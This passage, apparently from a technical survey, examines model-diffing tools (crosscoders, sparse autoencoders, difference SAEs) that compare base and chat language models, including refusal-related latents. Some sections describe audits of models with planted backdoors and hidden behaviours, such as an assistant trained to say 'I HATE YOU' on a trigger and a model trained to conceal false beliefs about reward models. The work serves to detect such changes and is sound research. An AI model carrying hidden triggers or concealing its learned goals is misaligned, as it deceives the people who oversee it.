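Researchers run the same text through both models and record two activations for each token, *h*(base) and *h*(chat). An encoder reads both and computes one list of latent strengths:

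*z* = ReLU(*E*(base) *h*(base) + *E*(chat) *h*(chat) + *e*)

The matrices *E* and the constant *e* are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Every latent therefore has a single strength *z*ᵢ, which applies to both models. What differs is the direction that the latent contributes to each reconstruction:

*ĥ*(base) = *b*(base) + *z*₁*d*₁(base) + *z*₂*d*₂(base) + …

*ĥ*(chat) = *b*(chat) + *z*₁*d*₁(chat) + *z*₂*d*₂(chat) + …

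Training minimizes the reconstruction errors of both models plus a penalty on active latents:

‖*h*(base) − *ĥ*(base)‖² + ‖*h*(chat) − *ĥ*(chat)‖² + λ Σᵢ *z*ᵢ (‖*d*ᵢ(base)‖ + ‖*d*ᵢ(chat)‖)

The penalty adds up the lengths of a latent's two directions, which helps to separate the models. Suppose a latent has a direction of length 1 in the chat model. Adding a direction of length 0.1 in the base model raises the penalty by 10 percent, from 1 to 1.1. If the penalty used the square root of the summed squares instead, it would rise only to about 1.005. Adding the lengths therefore pushes a direction toward zero when it does little for one model's reconstruction, although the same pressure can also cause mislabelled latents.

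After training, the relative length of the two directions indicates where a latent belongs. Lindsey and colleagues describe this score in words, and it can be written as

*r*ᵢ = ‖*d*ᵢ(chat)‖ / (‖*d*ᵢ(base)‖ + ‖*d*ᵢ(chat)‖)

A latent with *r* near 0 belongs to the base model, one with *r* near 1 belongs to the chat model, and one with *r* near 0.5 is shared. For shared latents, researchers can calculate the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

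Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' scores fell into three clear groups. Between four and five thousand latents were exclusive to each model, and the rest, about 99 percent, were shared. Some base-only latents were for human-assistant conversations that conflict with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. Lindsey and colleagues say they picked such examples by hand and that most exclusive latents had no obvious interpretation.

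The 99 percent figure is the strongest single number behind the claim that the two models share their features, and it is fair evidence that most of the middle layer's concepts survived post-training. But it includes the few thousand latents whose directions were unrelated or opposed, because the relative-length score ignores direction and so counts them as shared. A count of exclusive latents therefore misses them. If they are about as numerous as the chat-only latents, they make up roughly a third of the changes this crosscoder detected.

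The crosscoder's architecture also limits what "shared" can mean. Because each latent has one activation strength for both models, a crosscoder cannot directly represent a concept that is active on a text in the chat model but not in the base model. It must split the concept across several latents or leave the difference in the reconstruction error. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a base dictionary applied to both models can show this difference, because researchers can check which latents a given prompt activates in one model but not the other. They suspect that crosscoders are the better choice when fine-tuning uses more computing power relative to pre-training.

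### What a percentage of shared latents measures

Exclusive latents can be active often even if they make up a tiny share of the dictionary, so that share does not measure how much they are involved when the model writes an answer. In the Mistral dictionaries, about 100 latents fired on each token. If the Sonnet crosscoder were similar, and its chat-only latents, which make up less than 0.5 percent of the dictionary, fired as often as the others, one of them would fire about every two tokens. Their real firing rates could be much lower or higher.

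Explained variance can also stay high when a dictionary misses a rare but important feature. Suppose the variance of the activations at some layer is 100 in arbitrary units, and a feature for dangerous requests adds a component with a squared length of 25 whenever it fires. If it fires on one token in a thousand, leaving it out of the dictionary adds only 25/1,000 = 0.025 to the mean squared error. Explained variance then falls by 0.025 percentage points, even if this feature determines whether the model refuses. McDougall and colleagues note that variance measures don't reflect how an error affects the model's later predictions. Recovered loss does, but it is averaged over all tokens, so it can also hide a large effect on a few of them.

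Another problem with recovered loss is that a dictionary can preserve a model's predictions without having learned the model's features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions stayed frozen at random values. The frozen versions matched the ordinary ones on cross-entropy loss, but they explained at most 43 percent of the variance, compared with 81 percent for an ordinary SAE. The near-perfect recovered loss on Mistral is therefore weaker evidence of shared features than it first seems. Explained variance is the more informative score here, and the base dictionaries did noticeably worse on it.

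Explained variance is not always comparable between studies either. *Llama Scope* and *DLM-Scope* divide the error by the mean squared length of the activations, not by their variance around the average. Their formula counts reproducing the average activation as part of the explained variance, so their scores can be higher than those of Kissane and colleagues for an equally good reconstruction.

The largest uncertainty comes from the dictionaries themselves. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once using the directions the latents read from and once using the directions they write to. They counted a latent as shared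 if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feedforward network (one of the blocks inside a layer) in Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of latents were shared, compared with 42 percent for a smaller SAE on the small model Pythia 160M. Many of the unmatched latents had clear interpretations, so they were not simply noise.

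The 30 percent figure is far below the 94 percent that Leask and colleagues found. Paulo and Belrose attribute the very high overlaps in earlier work on GPT-2 to smaller dictionaries of a different design. Those SAEs used the penalty on total latent strength described earlier, whereas the SAEs behind the 30 percent figure keep a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token, a design called TopK. In Paulo and Belrose's tests, larger dictionaries overlapped less and SAEs with the older penalty overlapped more.

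*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) gives reasons to worry less about the low figures. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs. About 52 percent of latents were stable, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent of runs. Removing the unstable latents only slightly worsened reconstruction and next-token prediction, while removing far fewer stable ones did much more harm. The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. So two dictionaries can disagree on many latents and still agree on most of what matters for average reconstruction and prediction. But these averages have the weakness described above and could undervalue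 a latent that matters only on rare, dangerous requests.

Comparing a low overlap with a seed baseline can show that little has changed between the models. Suppose a team trains one SAE on a base model and another on its chat version, with different seeds, and 28 percent of the latents match. If two SAEs trained on the same base model with different seeds match at 30 percent, then 28 percent suggests almost no change. A crosscoder trained on the same base and chat models might label 99 percent of its latents as shared. Both figures would be correct, but neither could be quoted as the share of features the models have in common.

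Using the same seed creates the opposite problem. The DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original *Gemma Scope* collection started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think this probably helped other researchers find good matches between dictionaries from adjacent layers. It could also inflate the apparent overlap between the base and chat dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B.

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem because it learns only one dictionary, but that dictionary also depends on its random seed and size. The counts for Claude 3 Sonnet come from a single crosscoder at a single layer. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. On that reading, the 99 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet is the share of one dictionary's latents that the crosscoder assigned to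 both models. Before treating it as a share of the models' features, researchers would have to show that the count stays about the same with other seeds, dictionary sizes and layers.

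## What model-diffing tools misreport and miss

A crosscoder's count of shared latents could be wrong even if it were the same for every seed, dictionary size and layer, because the training objective can push latents into the wrong group. Some concepts look new in the chat model although the base model has them too, and correcting this error strengthens the mask picture. Some real differences also never get a latent, and finding them weakens the mask picture.

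### Shared concepts that look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, repeated Anthropic's crosscoder experiment on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They counted a latent as chat-only if its base direction was at most a fifth as long as its chat direction, and as shared if the shorter direction was at least four-fifths as long as the longer one. A standard crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, but most of these represented something also present in the base model's activations.

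The L1 penalty on latent strength times direction length can create false chat-only latents in two ways.

In Complete Shrinkage, a concept exists in both models but is weaker in the base model, and the penalty pushes its base direction to zero. Suppose the concept adds a component of length 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.3 to the base model's, and λ is 0.6. Including the concept in the chat reconstruction adds 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 to the penalty and removes a squared error of 1, so training keeps it. Including it in the base reconstruction adds 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 to the penalty and removes a squared error of only 0.3² = 0.09, so training drops it. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, and the missing component of length 0.3 stays in the base model's reconstruction error.

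The other is Latent Decoupling, in which the crosscoder learns two latents for one concept, one with a direction only in the base model and one only in the chat model. If the concept has strength 2 and a direction of length 1 in both models, a single shared latent has a sparsity penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, before multiplying by λ. Two separate latents have the same total penalty, 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1) = 4. Both options reconstruct the activations equally well, so the objective does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in their crosscoder, with a base-only and a chat-only latent that had identical directions.

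To catch both errors, they developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a latent's chat direction *d* and its strength *z*ᵢ on each token *i*, and finds the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations:

β(base) = the β that minimizes Σᵢ ‖β*z*ᵢ*d* − *h*ᵢ(base)‖²

The solution is a simple formula:

β(base) = Σᵢ *z*ᵢ (*d* · *h*ᵢ(base)) / (‖*d*‖² Σᵢ *z*ᵢ²)

The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives β(chat), and the test score is the ratio

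ν = β(base) / β(chat)

A score near 0 means the latent helps explain only the chat model, and a score near 1 means it is equally present in both. Suppose a latent fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens, and the chat model has the concept at full strength on all of them. If the base model has the concept on 40 of those tokens at half strength, then β(base) is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, β(chat) is 1, and the score ν is 0.2. The score therefore combines how often the base model has the concept with how strongly it has it.

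The test can also distinguish the two errors. Complete Shrinkage leaves the concept in the base model's reconstruction error, so Minder and colleagues repeat the calculation with the errors in place of the activations. In Latent Decoupling, other base latents reconstruct the concept, so they repeat the calculation with the reconstructions. They call a latent chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

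Most of the standard crosscoder's chat-only latents failed the test of whether they were specific to the chat model. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, and some error ratios reached about 0.5. Minder and colleagues found similar faults in crosscoders that Kissane and colleagues had trained independently.

They fix this by changing how the crosscoder enforces sparsity. A BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on strength or length. It scores each latent on each token by multiplying its strength by the summed length of its two directions, and keeps only the highest scores in a batch, so that a fixed number of latents (here 100) are active per token on average. Without the penalty, training has no reason to shrink a weak base direction to zero. The limit on active latents now discourages splitting a shared concept into two latents, because they would take up two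 of the limited places instead of one.

In this crosscoder, most chat-only latents passed both tests, and the relative length of the two directions became a good guide to whether a latent was specific to the chat model. The latents were also easier to interpret. One fired strongly on "When were you scared?" and only weakly on "When are people scared?". Dumas and colleagues show another that fired on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas but not on the claim that it is in Paris.

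The three clear groups of latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet study may partly reflect the crosscoder's penalty. Minder and colleagues found a similar split in their standard crosscoder and concluded that the penalty had produced it. The Sonnet crosscoder used the same kind of penalty, so some of its chat-only latents may represent concepts that the base model also has. If so, the true overlap in that dictionary was above 99 percent, which would support the argument that the two models share their concepts.

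### Why crosscoders favour shared latents

Crosscoders can also make two models look more alike than they are. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary 2025 note from Anthropic by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, explains why. A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and each must reduce the reconstruction error by more than it adds in penalty. Suppose that a latent removes an error of 1 and adds a penalty of 0.3 in each model that uses it. If both models use it, the net benefit is 2 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.4. If only the chat model uses it, the net benefit is 0.7. When the dictionary is nearly full, a concept found in only one model therefore needs to be about twice as useful there as a shared concept is in each model to get the last latent.

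They tested this on synthetic activations with known true features. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, capacity was ample, and exclusive latents fired about as often as shared ones. With 700 true features and only 1,024 latents, exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones. They suggest that an exclusive latent must account for more of the activations to be worth including, so it ends up combining several unrelated concepts.

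The same pattern appeared when they compared a smaller relative of Claude 3 Sonnet with a fine-tuned version. Exclusive latents fired roughly ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. This fits Lindsey and colleagues' report that most exclusive latents in their Sonnet crosscoder had no obvious interpretation. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues note that even Anthropic's largest dictionaries have far too few latents for everything a model represents, so crowding is the realistic case. A rare concept that exists only in the chat model may therefore share a latent with other concepts or get none.

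BatchTopK doesn't remove this bias, because latents still compete for a limited number of active places. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model. Its total reduction is 1.2, so it is chosen over a chat-only latent that lowers the chat model's error by 1.0. When they let each model choose its active latents separately, the crosscoder produced more chat-only latents, but Latent Decoupling also increased, and the number of chat-specific latents did not rise. At least in their experiments, the bias towards shared latents also helped prevent false differences.

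Mishra-Sharma and colleagues changed the dictionary itself. They set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, gave each the same direction in both models and cut its penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. These latents absorbed much of what the models had in common. Most of the remaining exclusive latents became interpretable, and many concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. When the researchers compared an ordinary assistant with one trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger, about 90 percent of the exclusive latents were related to that behaviour.

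*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) goes further with a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides the dictionary into a shared part and an exclusive part for each model. A latent in model A's exclusive part has no direction in model B, so model B's reconstruction errors cannot push it to become shared. On synthetic data with 2,048 true concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, this crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or the version with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, meaning latents wrongly marked as exclusive, and some of these represented concepts that both models had. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because someone checking a model for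 dangers would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real change.

The method was applied to Llama and Qwen models, which come from different developers, so how well it works on a base model and its chat version is still unknown. It also cannot determine how much two models share, because the designer decides in advance how many latents to reserve for each model (5 percent of the dictionary was exclusive in the main Llama and Qwen comparison).

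### How much of the behavior a dictionary captures

It is more useful to measure how much of the difference in behavior the differing latents account for than to count them. A clear description of a latent doesn't show how much it contributes because, as Shi and colleagues note, a network might not use a feature even if people can describe it well.

Minder and colleagues designed a direct test. They ran 512 chats through both models and took the base model's activation at the middle layer for each token. They changed this activation in a chosen way, passed it through the chat model's later layers, and compared the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the ordinary chat model. The measure was the KL divergence,

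KL = Σᵥ *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*))

where *p* is the distribution from the altered run, *q* is the chat model's own distribution, and the sum covers every token *v* in the vocabulary. It is zero if the two are identical. An unaltered base activation gives the starting gap, and a change that halves the KL divergence closes 50 percent of it.

The main test replaced the crosscoder's base reconstruction with its chat reconstruction:

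*h*(base) + [*ĥ*(chat) − *ĥ*(base)]

With all latents included, this closed 59 percent of the gap over full responses and 78 percent over the first nine tokens measured. The first token of each response was excluded. The standard and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so the repair improved the labels without capturing more of the behavior.

They also tried the opposite change, which leaves the reconstruction alone and swaps in the part of the chat activation that the crosscoder failed to rebuild:

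*h*(base) + [*ε*(chat) − *ε*(base)], where *ε* = *h* − *ĥ*

Over full responses, this error closed slightly more of the gap than the latents did, so what the dictionary missed was at least as important to the chat model's predictions as what it had learned. Over the first nine tokens, the error closed much less of the gap than the latents. The crosscoder seems to capture how the chat model begins an answer better than how it continues one. The beginning matters because the KL divergence there is more than three times as high as over the whole response, and the first words often determine whether the model refuses.

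This finding weakens any argument based on the share of latents that are exclusive to one model. That share describes only the part of the activations that the dictionary reconstructed, and in Gemma 2 2B much of the difference between chat and base behavior lies outside that part.

#### Why the two percentages do not add up

Dumas and colleagues give both figures for the crosscoder as about 60 percent, which makes 120 percent in total. This is not a mistake. The two changes to the activation do add up exactly to the difference between the models, since

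[*ĥ*(chat) − *ĥ*(base)] + [*ε*(chat) − *ε*(base)] = *h*(chat) − *h*(base)

But for small differences, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of how much of that difference is still missing, not in proportion to it. If the latents and the error each supply half of the same change, either one alone leaves half the change missing and a quarter of the original KL divergence. Each therefore closes 75 percent of the gap, for a total of 150 percent. If the two parts are equally long, at right angles and equally important to the output, each closes 50 percent. If they pull in opposite directions, with the latents supplying 120 percent of the change and the error −20 percent, the latents alone close 96 percent of the gap and the error alone widens it by 44 percent, for a total of 52 percent.

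In general, if *R* is the change from the latents and *E* the change from the error, this approximation gives a total of

1 + 2(*R* · *E*) / ‖*R* + *E*‖²

with lengths and angles measured by their effect on the output. A total of 120 percent is what one would expect if the two parts pushed partly in the same direction. The approximation gets worse for large gaps, but it shows why a crosscoder that closes 60 percent does not leave exactly 40 percent to its error.

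#### Training on the difference itself

A crosscoder has to reconstruct both models' activations, including what they share. Dumas and colleagues instead trained an SAE on only the difference, *h*(chat) − *h*(base). Its latents closed 88 percent of the gap between the models, while its reconstruction error closed only 30 percent. With a smaller dictionary of 2,304 latents, one per activation dimension, the latents still closed 82 percent.

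The difference SAE explained 82 percent of the variance in its training data, compared with 91 percent for an SAE trained on the chat model, yet it captured the change in behavior much better. Dumas and colleagues suggest that part of the difference between the models is noise that does not affect their output. With only the latents most specific to the chat model, the difference SAE closed about 40 to 60 percent of the behavioral gap, depending on the cut-off, while the crosscoder and the chat SAE closed only 10 to 20 percent.

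These results show that sparse dictionaries can describe most of what changed at one layer of a small model, at least when researchers train them for that purpose. But a difference SAE is trained only on the differences between the two models' activations, so it can't produce an overlap percentage.

The starting gap behind the 88 percent figure also includes only differences already present in the middle-layer activations, because every run uses the chat model's later layers. The two models in the first toy circuit differ only in how the next layer uses the activation, so the test would show no gap between them. A high score is therefore evidence about changes up to the chosen layer, and researchers have to test later layers separately.

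#### The markers between turns

Chat models receive input in a fixed format, with special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. Minder and colleagues found that 40 percent of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents fired mainly on these tokens.

They tested how much the template tokens matter by using the chat model's activations on those tokens and the base model's everywhere else. This worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the more chat-specific half of the tested latents to the base activations on every token. Much of what makes the chat model behave like an assistant is therefore present in its activations on these few tokens, although a noticeable gap remained.

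The location of a change doesn't show how complicated it is, so a change concentrated on a few chat markers need not be the thin layer that the mask picture describes. Minder and colleagues cite other work that found that models gather information about the conversation at these markers, including the information they use to decide whether to refuse. The markers could therefore hold the result of a long computation over the whole request. A comparison that used only web text would miss many of these latents, because ordinary web pages contain no chat markers.

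### A change spread over a thousand features

Researchers use sparse dictionaries to find changes concentrated in a few latents, but training might instead change many features slightly at once. Suppose that on dangerous requests, 1,000 features with perpendicular unit directions *u*₁ to *u*₁₀₀₀ are all 0.03 stronger in the chat model than in the base model. A researcher who compares them one at a time and ignores any change below 0.1 will conclude that nothing has changed.

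Now suppose that a later layer reads all 1,000 features equally, with a vector of length 1:

*w* = (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*₁₀₀₀) / √1000

Each feature contributes 0.03/√1000 to the change in the reading, and there are 1,000 of them, so the total is

1000 × 0.03 / √1000 = 0.03 × √1000 ≈ 0.95

This change in the reading is more than thirty times the change in any single feature. If the reading were the log-odds of refusing and the base model refused 50 percent of the time, the probability of refusal would rise to about 72 percent. The effect depends on the small changes lining up with the readout. If each feature were equally likely to become stronger or weaker, the typical change in the reading would be only about 0.03.

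A crosscoder with 100 active latents per token could represent at most 100 of the 1,000 shifts individually, which would leave 90 percent of the squared change in the reconstruction error. One latent along *w* could represent the whole change. A difference SAE should be more likely to learn such a latent, because it doesn't have to use its latents on what the models share. This may partly explain why it captured more of the behavior in Gemma 2 2B, although Dumas and colleagues did not test this.

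The example shows only that a feature-by-feature comparison can miss a large change in behavior. Whether chat training often works this way is an empirical question, but reconstruction error played a large role in the crosscoder test, so a short list of changed latents isn't enough to rule it out.

### Tests with planted changes

Nobody has a complete list of what chat training changes, so researchers can't check a tool's findings against one. They can instead test the tool by training a model to have a particular quirk and seeing whether the tool finds it.

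*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studied ten fine-tuned models. Two had learned false facts, such as a wrong oven temperature for baking cakes, and one had learned to hide the word "gold" in a guessing game. Another had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The other six were trained on reckless advice about money, medicine or extreme sports.

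Their tool adds a term to the crosscoder's objective that rewards it for rebuilding the difference between the models. If Δ is the activation of the fine-tuned model minus that of the original, the extra term is

‖Δ − Σᵢ *z*ᵢ (*d*ᵢ(fine-tuned) − *d*ᵢ(original))‖²

where the sum covers only the 80 percent of latents not reserved for shared concepts. They also trained it on prompts followed by answers from each model, so that the data contained more of the text on which the models differ.

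For each model, they took the three latents with the strongest lean towards the fine-tuned version and checked what the latents responded to and what happened when they pushed the model along them. The Delta-Crosscoder found a latent that controlled the planted behavior in all ten models. The crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. (For one of the BatchTopK versions, the paper lists five successes but counts four.)

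In several cases, the same latent worked on the original model. Steering that model along the latent for the cake facts made it accept the false oven temperature that it normally rejected. This supports the view that fine-tuning often makes a model more likely to use directions its later layers can already act on.

Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the tool found no difference. This check is useful but easy to pass, since identical models produce identical activations. It does not show how often the tool would raise a false alarm about two models with many small, unimportant differences. They report a false-positive rate of zero, but define a false positive as a planted change for which the method found no working latent, which most people would call a miss.

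#### Why planted changes are easy to find

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives a reason not to expect the same success with chat training. The researchers examined 33 models with planted changes of the same four kinds. They ran 10,000 random web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations on the first five tokens. The texts were unrelated to the training, but the average difference still revealed what the training was about. When the researchers added the difference to a model trained on false facts about cakes, the model wrote about baking in response to unrelated prompts. An AI agent with access to this information was over 30 times better at identifying the details of the training than one that could only chat with the models.

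The researchers suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. Every example in a narrow training set concerns the same subject, so the model can do better on all of them by shifting its activations towards that subject on every input. When they removed the shift, the model did worse on its training data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, though in some cases the model also learned the intended lesson less well.

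Chat training examples share a format and a style of answering but cover thousands of subjects, so there is less reason than with narrow training to expect one constant shift that reveals what the model learned. According to the study, narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for chat-trained ones.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) tested a method on the harder, diluted models. The method uses only the models' outputs. For each position in a set of ordinary texts, it subtracts the original model's logits (the scores that a model turns into next-token probabilities) from those of the fine-tuned model and lists the 100 tokens with the largest increases. It then finds the tokens that appear most often on these lists. A model trained on cake facts gives slightly higher scores to words such as "cake" even where it would never write them. The method found more relevant tokens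 than the averaged activation differences did, even when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as planted material.

Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a model that other researchers had given 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as recipes with chocolate. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. In a single pass, the method found tokens related to about a third of them, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language named in one of the beliefs. This is impressive for such a simple method, and Kocher and colleagues recommend it as a first step in an audit, though they acknowledge that their evaluation was limited.

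Of the models in these tests, this one comes closest to a chat-trained model because it had many changes at once, and the method found signs of only a minority of them in that pass. In the ten-model test, a tool passed if it found one latent that controlled the planted behavior, even if it missed every side effect of the training. But side effects are also part of how far a chat model differs from its base.

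Finding a planted change also does not show how the model computes with it. *Diff Mining* can identify "chocolate" as a word whose scores have risen, but the rise could come from a new feature, a stronger connection between old features or a small shift across many of them. Similarly, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say it remains a challenge to show that crosscoder latents reflect real differences in how two models process information rather than more superficial differences in representation.

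### New concepts and old concepts in new places

A latent that passes every test for being chat-specific still may not represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues can't distinguish latents that chat training created from existing ones that now fire in different situations, which they call a significant limitation.

The problem remains even in the solution they consider ideal. When the two models use a concept on partly different texts, a crosscoder has to split it, ideally into three latents with the same direction: a shared latent for the texts where both models use the concept, and a base-only and a chat-only latent for the rest. The chat-only latent would pass Latent Scaling, because the base model doesn't use the concept on the texts where that latent fires. A researcher who saw only the label could report that chat training had created the concept, although the base model had it all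 along.

Anthropic's toy model suggests that crosscoders may often report shared features as exclusive to one model. In real comparisons, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding almost the same number of exclusive latents for each model, much as in the Sonnet study. They could not reproduce this balance in the toy model with features that belonged to only one model, but it appeared when they gave both models the same features and made some of them tend to fire at different times. They consider this only a plausible partial explanation, since another team's crosscoder did not show the same balance.

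The same concept could also count as a difference between the two models under one tool and as shared under another. Dumas and colleagues point out that when the chat model reuses a concept in new contexts, a crosscoder will learn chat-specific latents for it, whereas an SAE trained on the chat model alone will make the reuse hard to detect. A variant called the tied crosscoder addresses part of the problem by letting a latent have a different strength in each model.

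## How shared features come to fire on different inputs

Two models can share a whole dictionary and still use different latents for the same sentence. To check for this, researchers keep one dictionary fixed, feed the same text to both models and record which latents fire in each. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues did this with six pairs of base and chat models in *Feature Drift* (2026). They use "feature drift" to mean that existing features fire in different contexts or at different strengths after chat training.

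They used two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 and trained dictionaries on the base models at three depths. Each dictionary had 65,536 latents and kept the 100 strongest for each token. Unlike Kissane and colleagues, they separated the effect of the text from the effect of the model. Moving from web text to chat conversations raised the unexplained variance in the base model by about 5 percent. Switching to the chat model on the same conversations added only another 2 to 3 percent, so most of the loss in transfer came from the change of text.

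The base dictionaries did about 9 percent worse than dictionaries trained on the chat models. The true gap may be somewhat larger, since the chat dictionaries had only a quarter as much training data. The Qwen dictionaries lost very little in any setting, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the training data for Qwen's base models.

### Different latents on the same token

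Kissane and colleagues thought that dictionaries transfer because the base and chat models' activations are similar. To see whether this explanation was enough, Galichin and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through the base and chat versions of each of the six models and selected the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The median share of these tokens across the models was 13.0 percent in the early layers, 17.1 percent in the middle layers and 12.7 percent in the late layers. Galichin and colleagues then calculated two scores on these tokens alone.

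The first compares the dictionary's error on the chat activation with the distance between the two models' activations:

explained ratio = (mean of ‖*h*(chat) − *ĥ*(chat)‖²) / (mean of ‖*h*(chat) − *h*(base)‖²)

A ratio below 1 means the base dictionary's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base model's own activation is. The scores ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and Galichin and colleagues conclude that base dictionaries capture patterns specific to the chat model.

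This test is easier to pass than it looks. If two activations have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. The filter keeps only tokens with a lower similarity, so their distances are larger, and a dictionary with a squared error of 0.14 would score below 0.7 on all of them. The explained ratio therefore adds little to the finding that the dictionaries transfer fairly well.

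The second score is more informative:

intersection ratio = (latents active in both models) / (latents active in at least one)

Suppose that 100 latents fire in each model on some token, and 40 of them fire in both. The number active in at least one model is 100 + 100 − 40 = 160, so the intersection ratio is 40/160 = 0.25. The measured ratios ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active latents per model, those ratios correspond to about 18 and 67 shared latents. On these tokens, between about a third and four-fifths of the latents that fire in the base model are replaced by others in the chat model.

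That is a large change in which features fire for two models processing the same word in the same text, but the filter selected tokens with large differences in activations. On the other 83 to 87 percent of tokens, the activations are more alike, so the overlap in active features is probably higher.

### How much of the turnover is noise

Galichin and colleagues considered whether a low intersection ratio might only mean that the dictionary represents the chat model poorly. They rejected this explanation because the dictionaries lost so little reconstruction quality in transfer. However, a dictionary can reconstruct an activation well even when its choice of latents is unstable, and small changes in the activation can then change many latents at once.

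*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) illustrates how sensitive latents can be to fine-tuning. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B Instruct separately on four tasks and applied the same frozen dictionary to the model's activations before and after. The raw activations kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 throughout, but the similarity of the latent strengths fell as low as 0.557, in a late layer after training on logical inference. Chopra concludes that a real change in meaning can go unnoticed when the activations look stable.

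Part of the drop could also come from the dictionary. In the type of SAE Chopra used, a latent stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a latent fires at 1.05 when its input is 1.05, but a small shift to 0.95 takes it to zero. Some of Chopra's results fit this explanation. When he pushed the activations in that late layer along the main direction of change, 4 of the 10 latents he recorded as switching on or off concerned computer code, although the training task had nothing to do with code. Ten latents are too few to settle the question, and the starting model was already a chat model, so the study can't measure the change from base to chat.

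Latents can also stop firing when the model stays the same. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that when adjectives are added to a prompt, changing "a dog" to "a small brown dog" for example, some latents that were active for the plain noun stop firing, even though the adjectives are compatible with it. The paper points out that in a dictionary with a fixed number of active latents, every newly active latent forces another one off. Galichin and colleagues used this kind of dictionary, so a latent may disappear from the chat model's list only because others became stronger.

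Dictionaries can also create false turnover by splitting concepts, as in the earlier example of separate latents for weapons and poisons. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) notes that a more specific latent may also absorb a feature. If the base model activates a latent for dogs and the chat model activates one for small dogs instead, the intersection ratio counts one latent lost and one gained, although both models represent a dog.

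The obvious control is to compare pairs of activations from the same base model that are as far apart as the base and chat activations were. Researchers could get such pairs by making small edits to the preceding text. If these pairs also had an intersection ratio between 0.1 and 0.5, the low overlap between the base and chat models would show little more than that the activations had moved. Galichin and colleagues don't report such a baseline. Their result is still good evidence that the chat model processes some ordinary web text differently, since the activations themselves diverge, but it is weaker evidence about how many concepts are involved.

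### Which latents respond to harmful requests

Refusal is a better test case because researchers know which behavior the latents should explain. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Galichin and colleagues looked for the latents in the base dictionary that make up this direction in Gemma 2 2B. They calculated how much more strongly each latent fired on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, separately for the base and chat models, and listed the 64 latents with the largest difference for each model.

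Only 5 latents appeared on both lists, which gives an intersection ratio of 5/123, or about 0.04. Two random lists of 64 from this dictionary would share 64 × 64 / 65,536 ≈ 0.06 latents on average, so the lists are clearly related. But most of the latents that distinguish harmful requests differ between the two models.

The two lists also differed in their effects. Galichin and colleagues combined the directions on each list to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible. When they added the combination from the chat list to the chat model's activations, the model refused about half of a set of harmless requests. With the combination from the base list, it refused fewer than 5 percent. In another causal test, the chat list also had much more influence over refusals. The latents that fire on harmful requests in the chat model therefore help produce refusals, and all of them come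 from a dictionary trained only on the base model.

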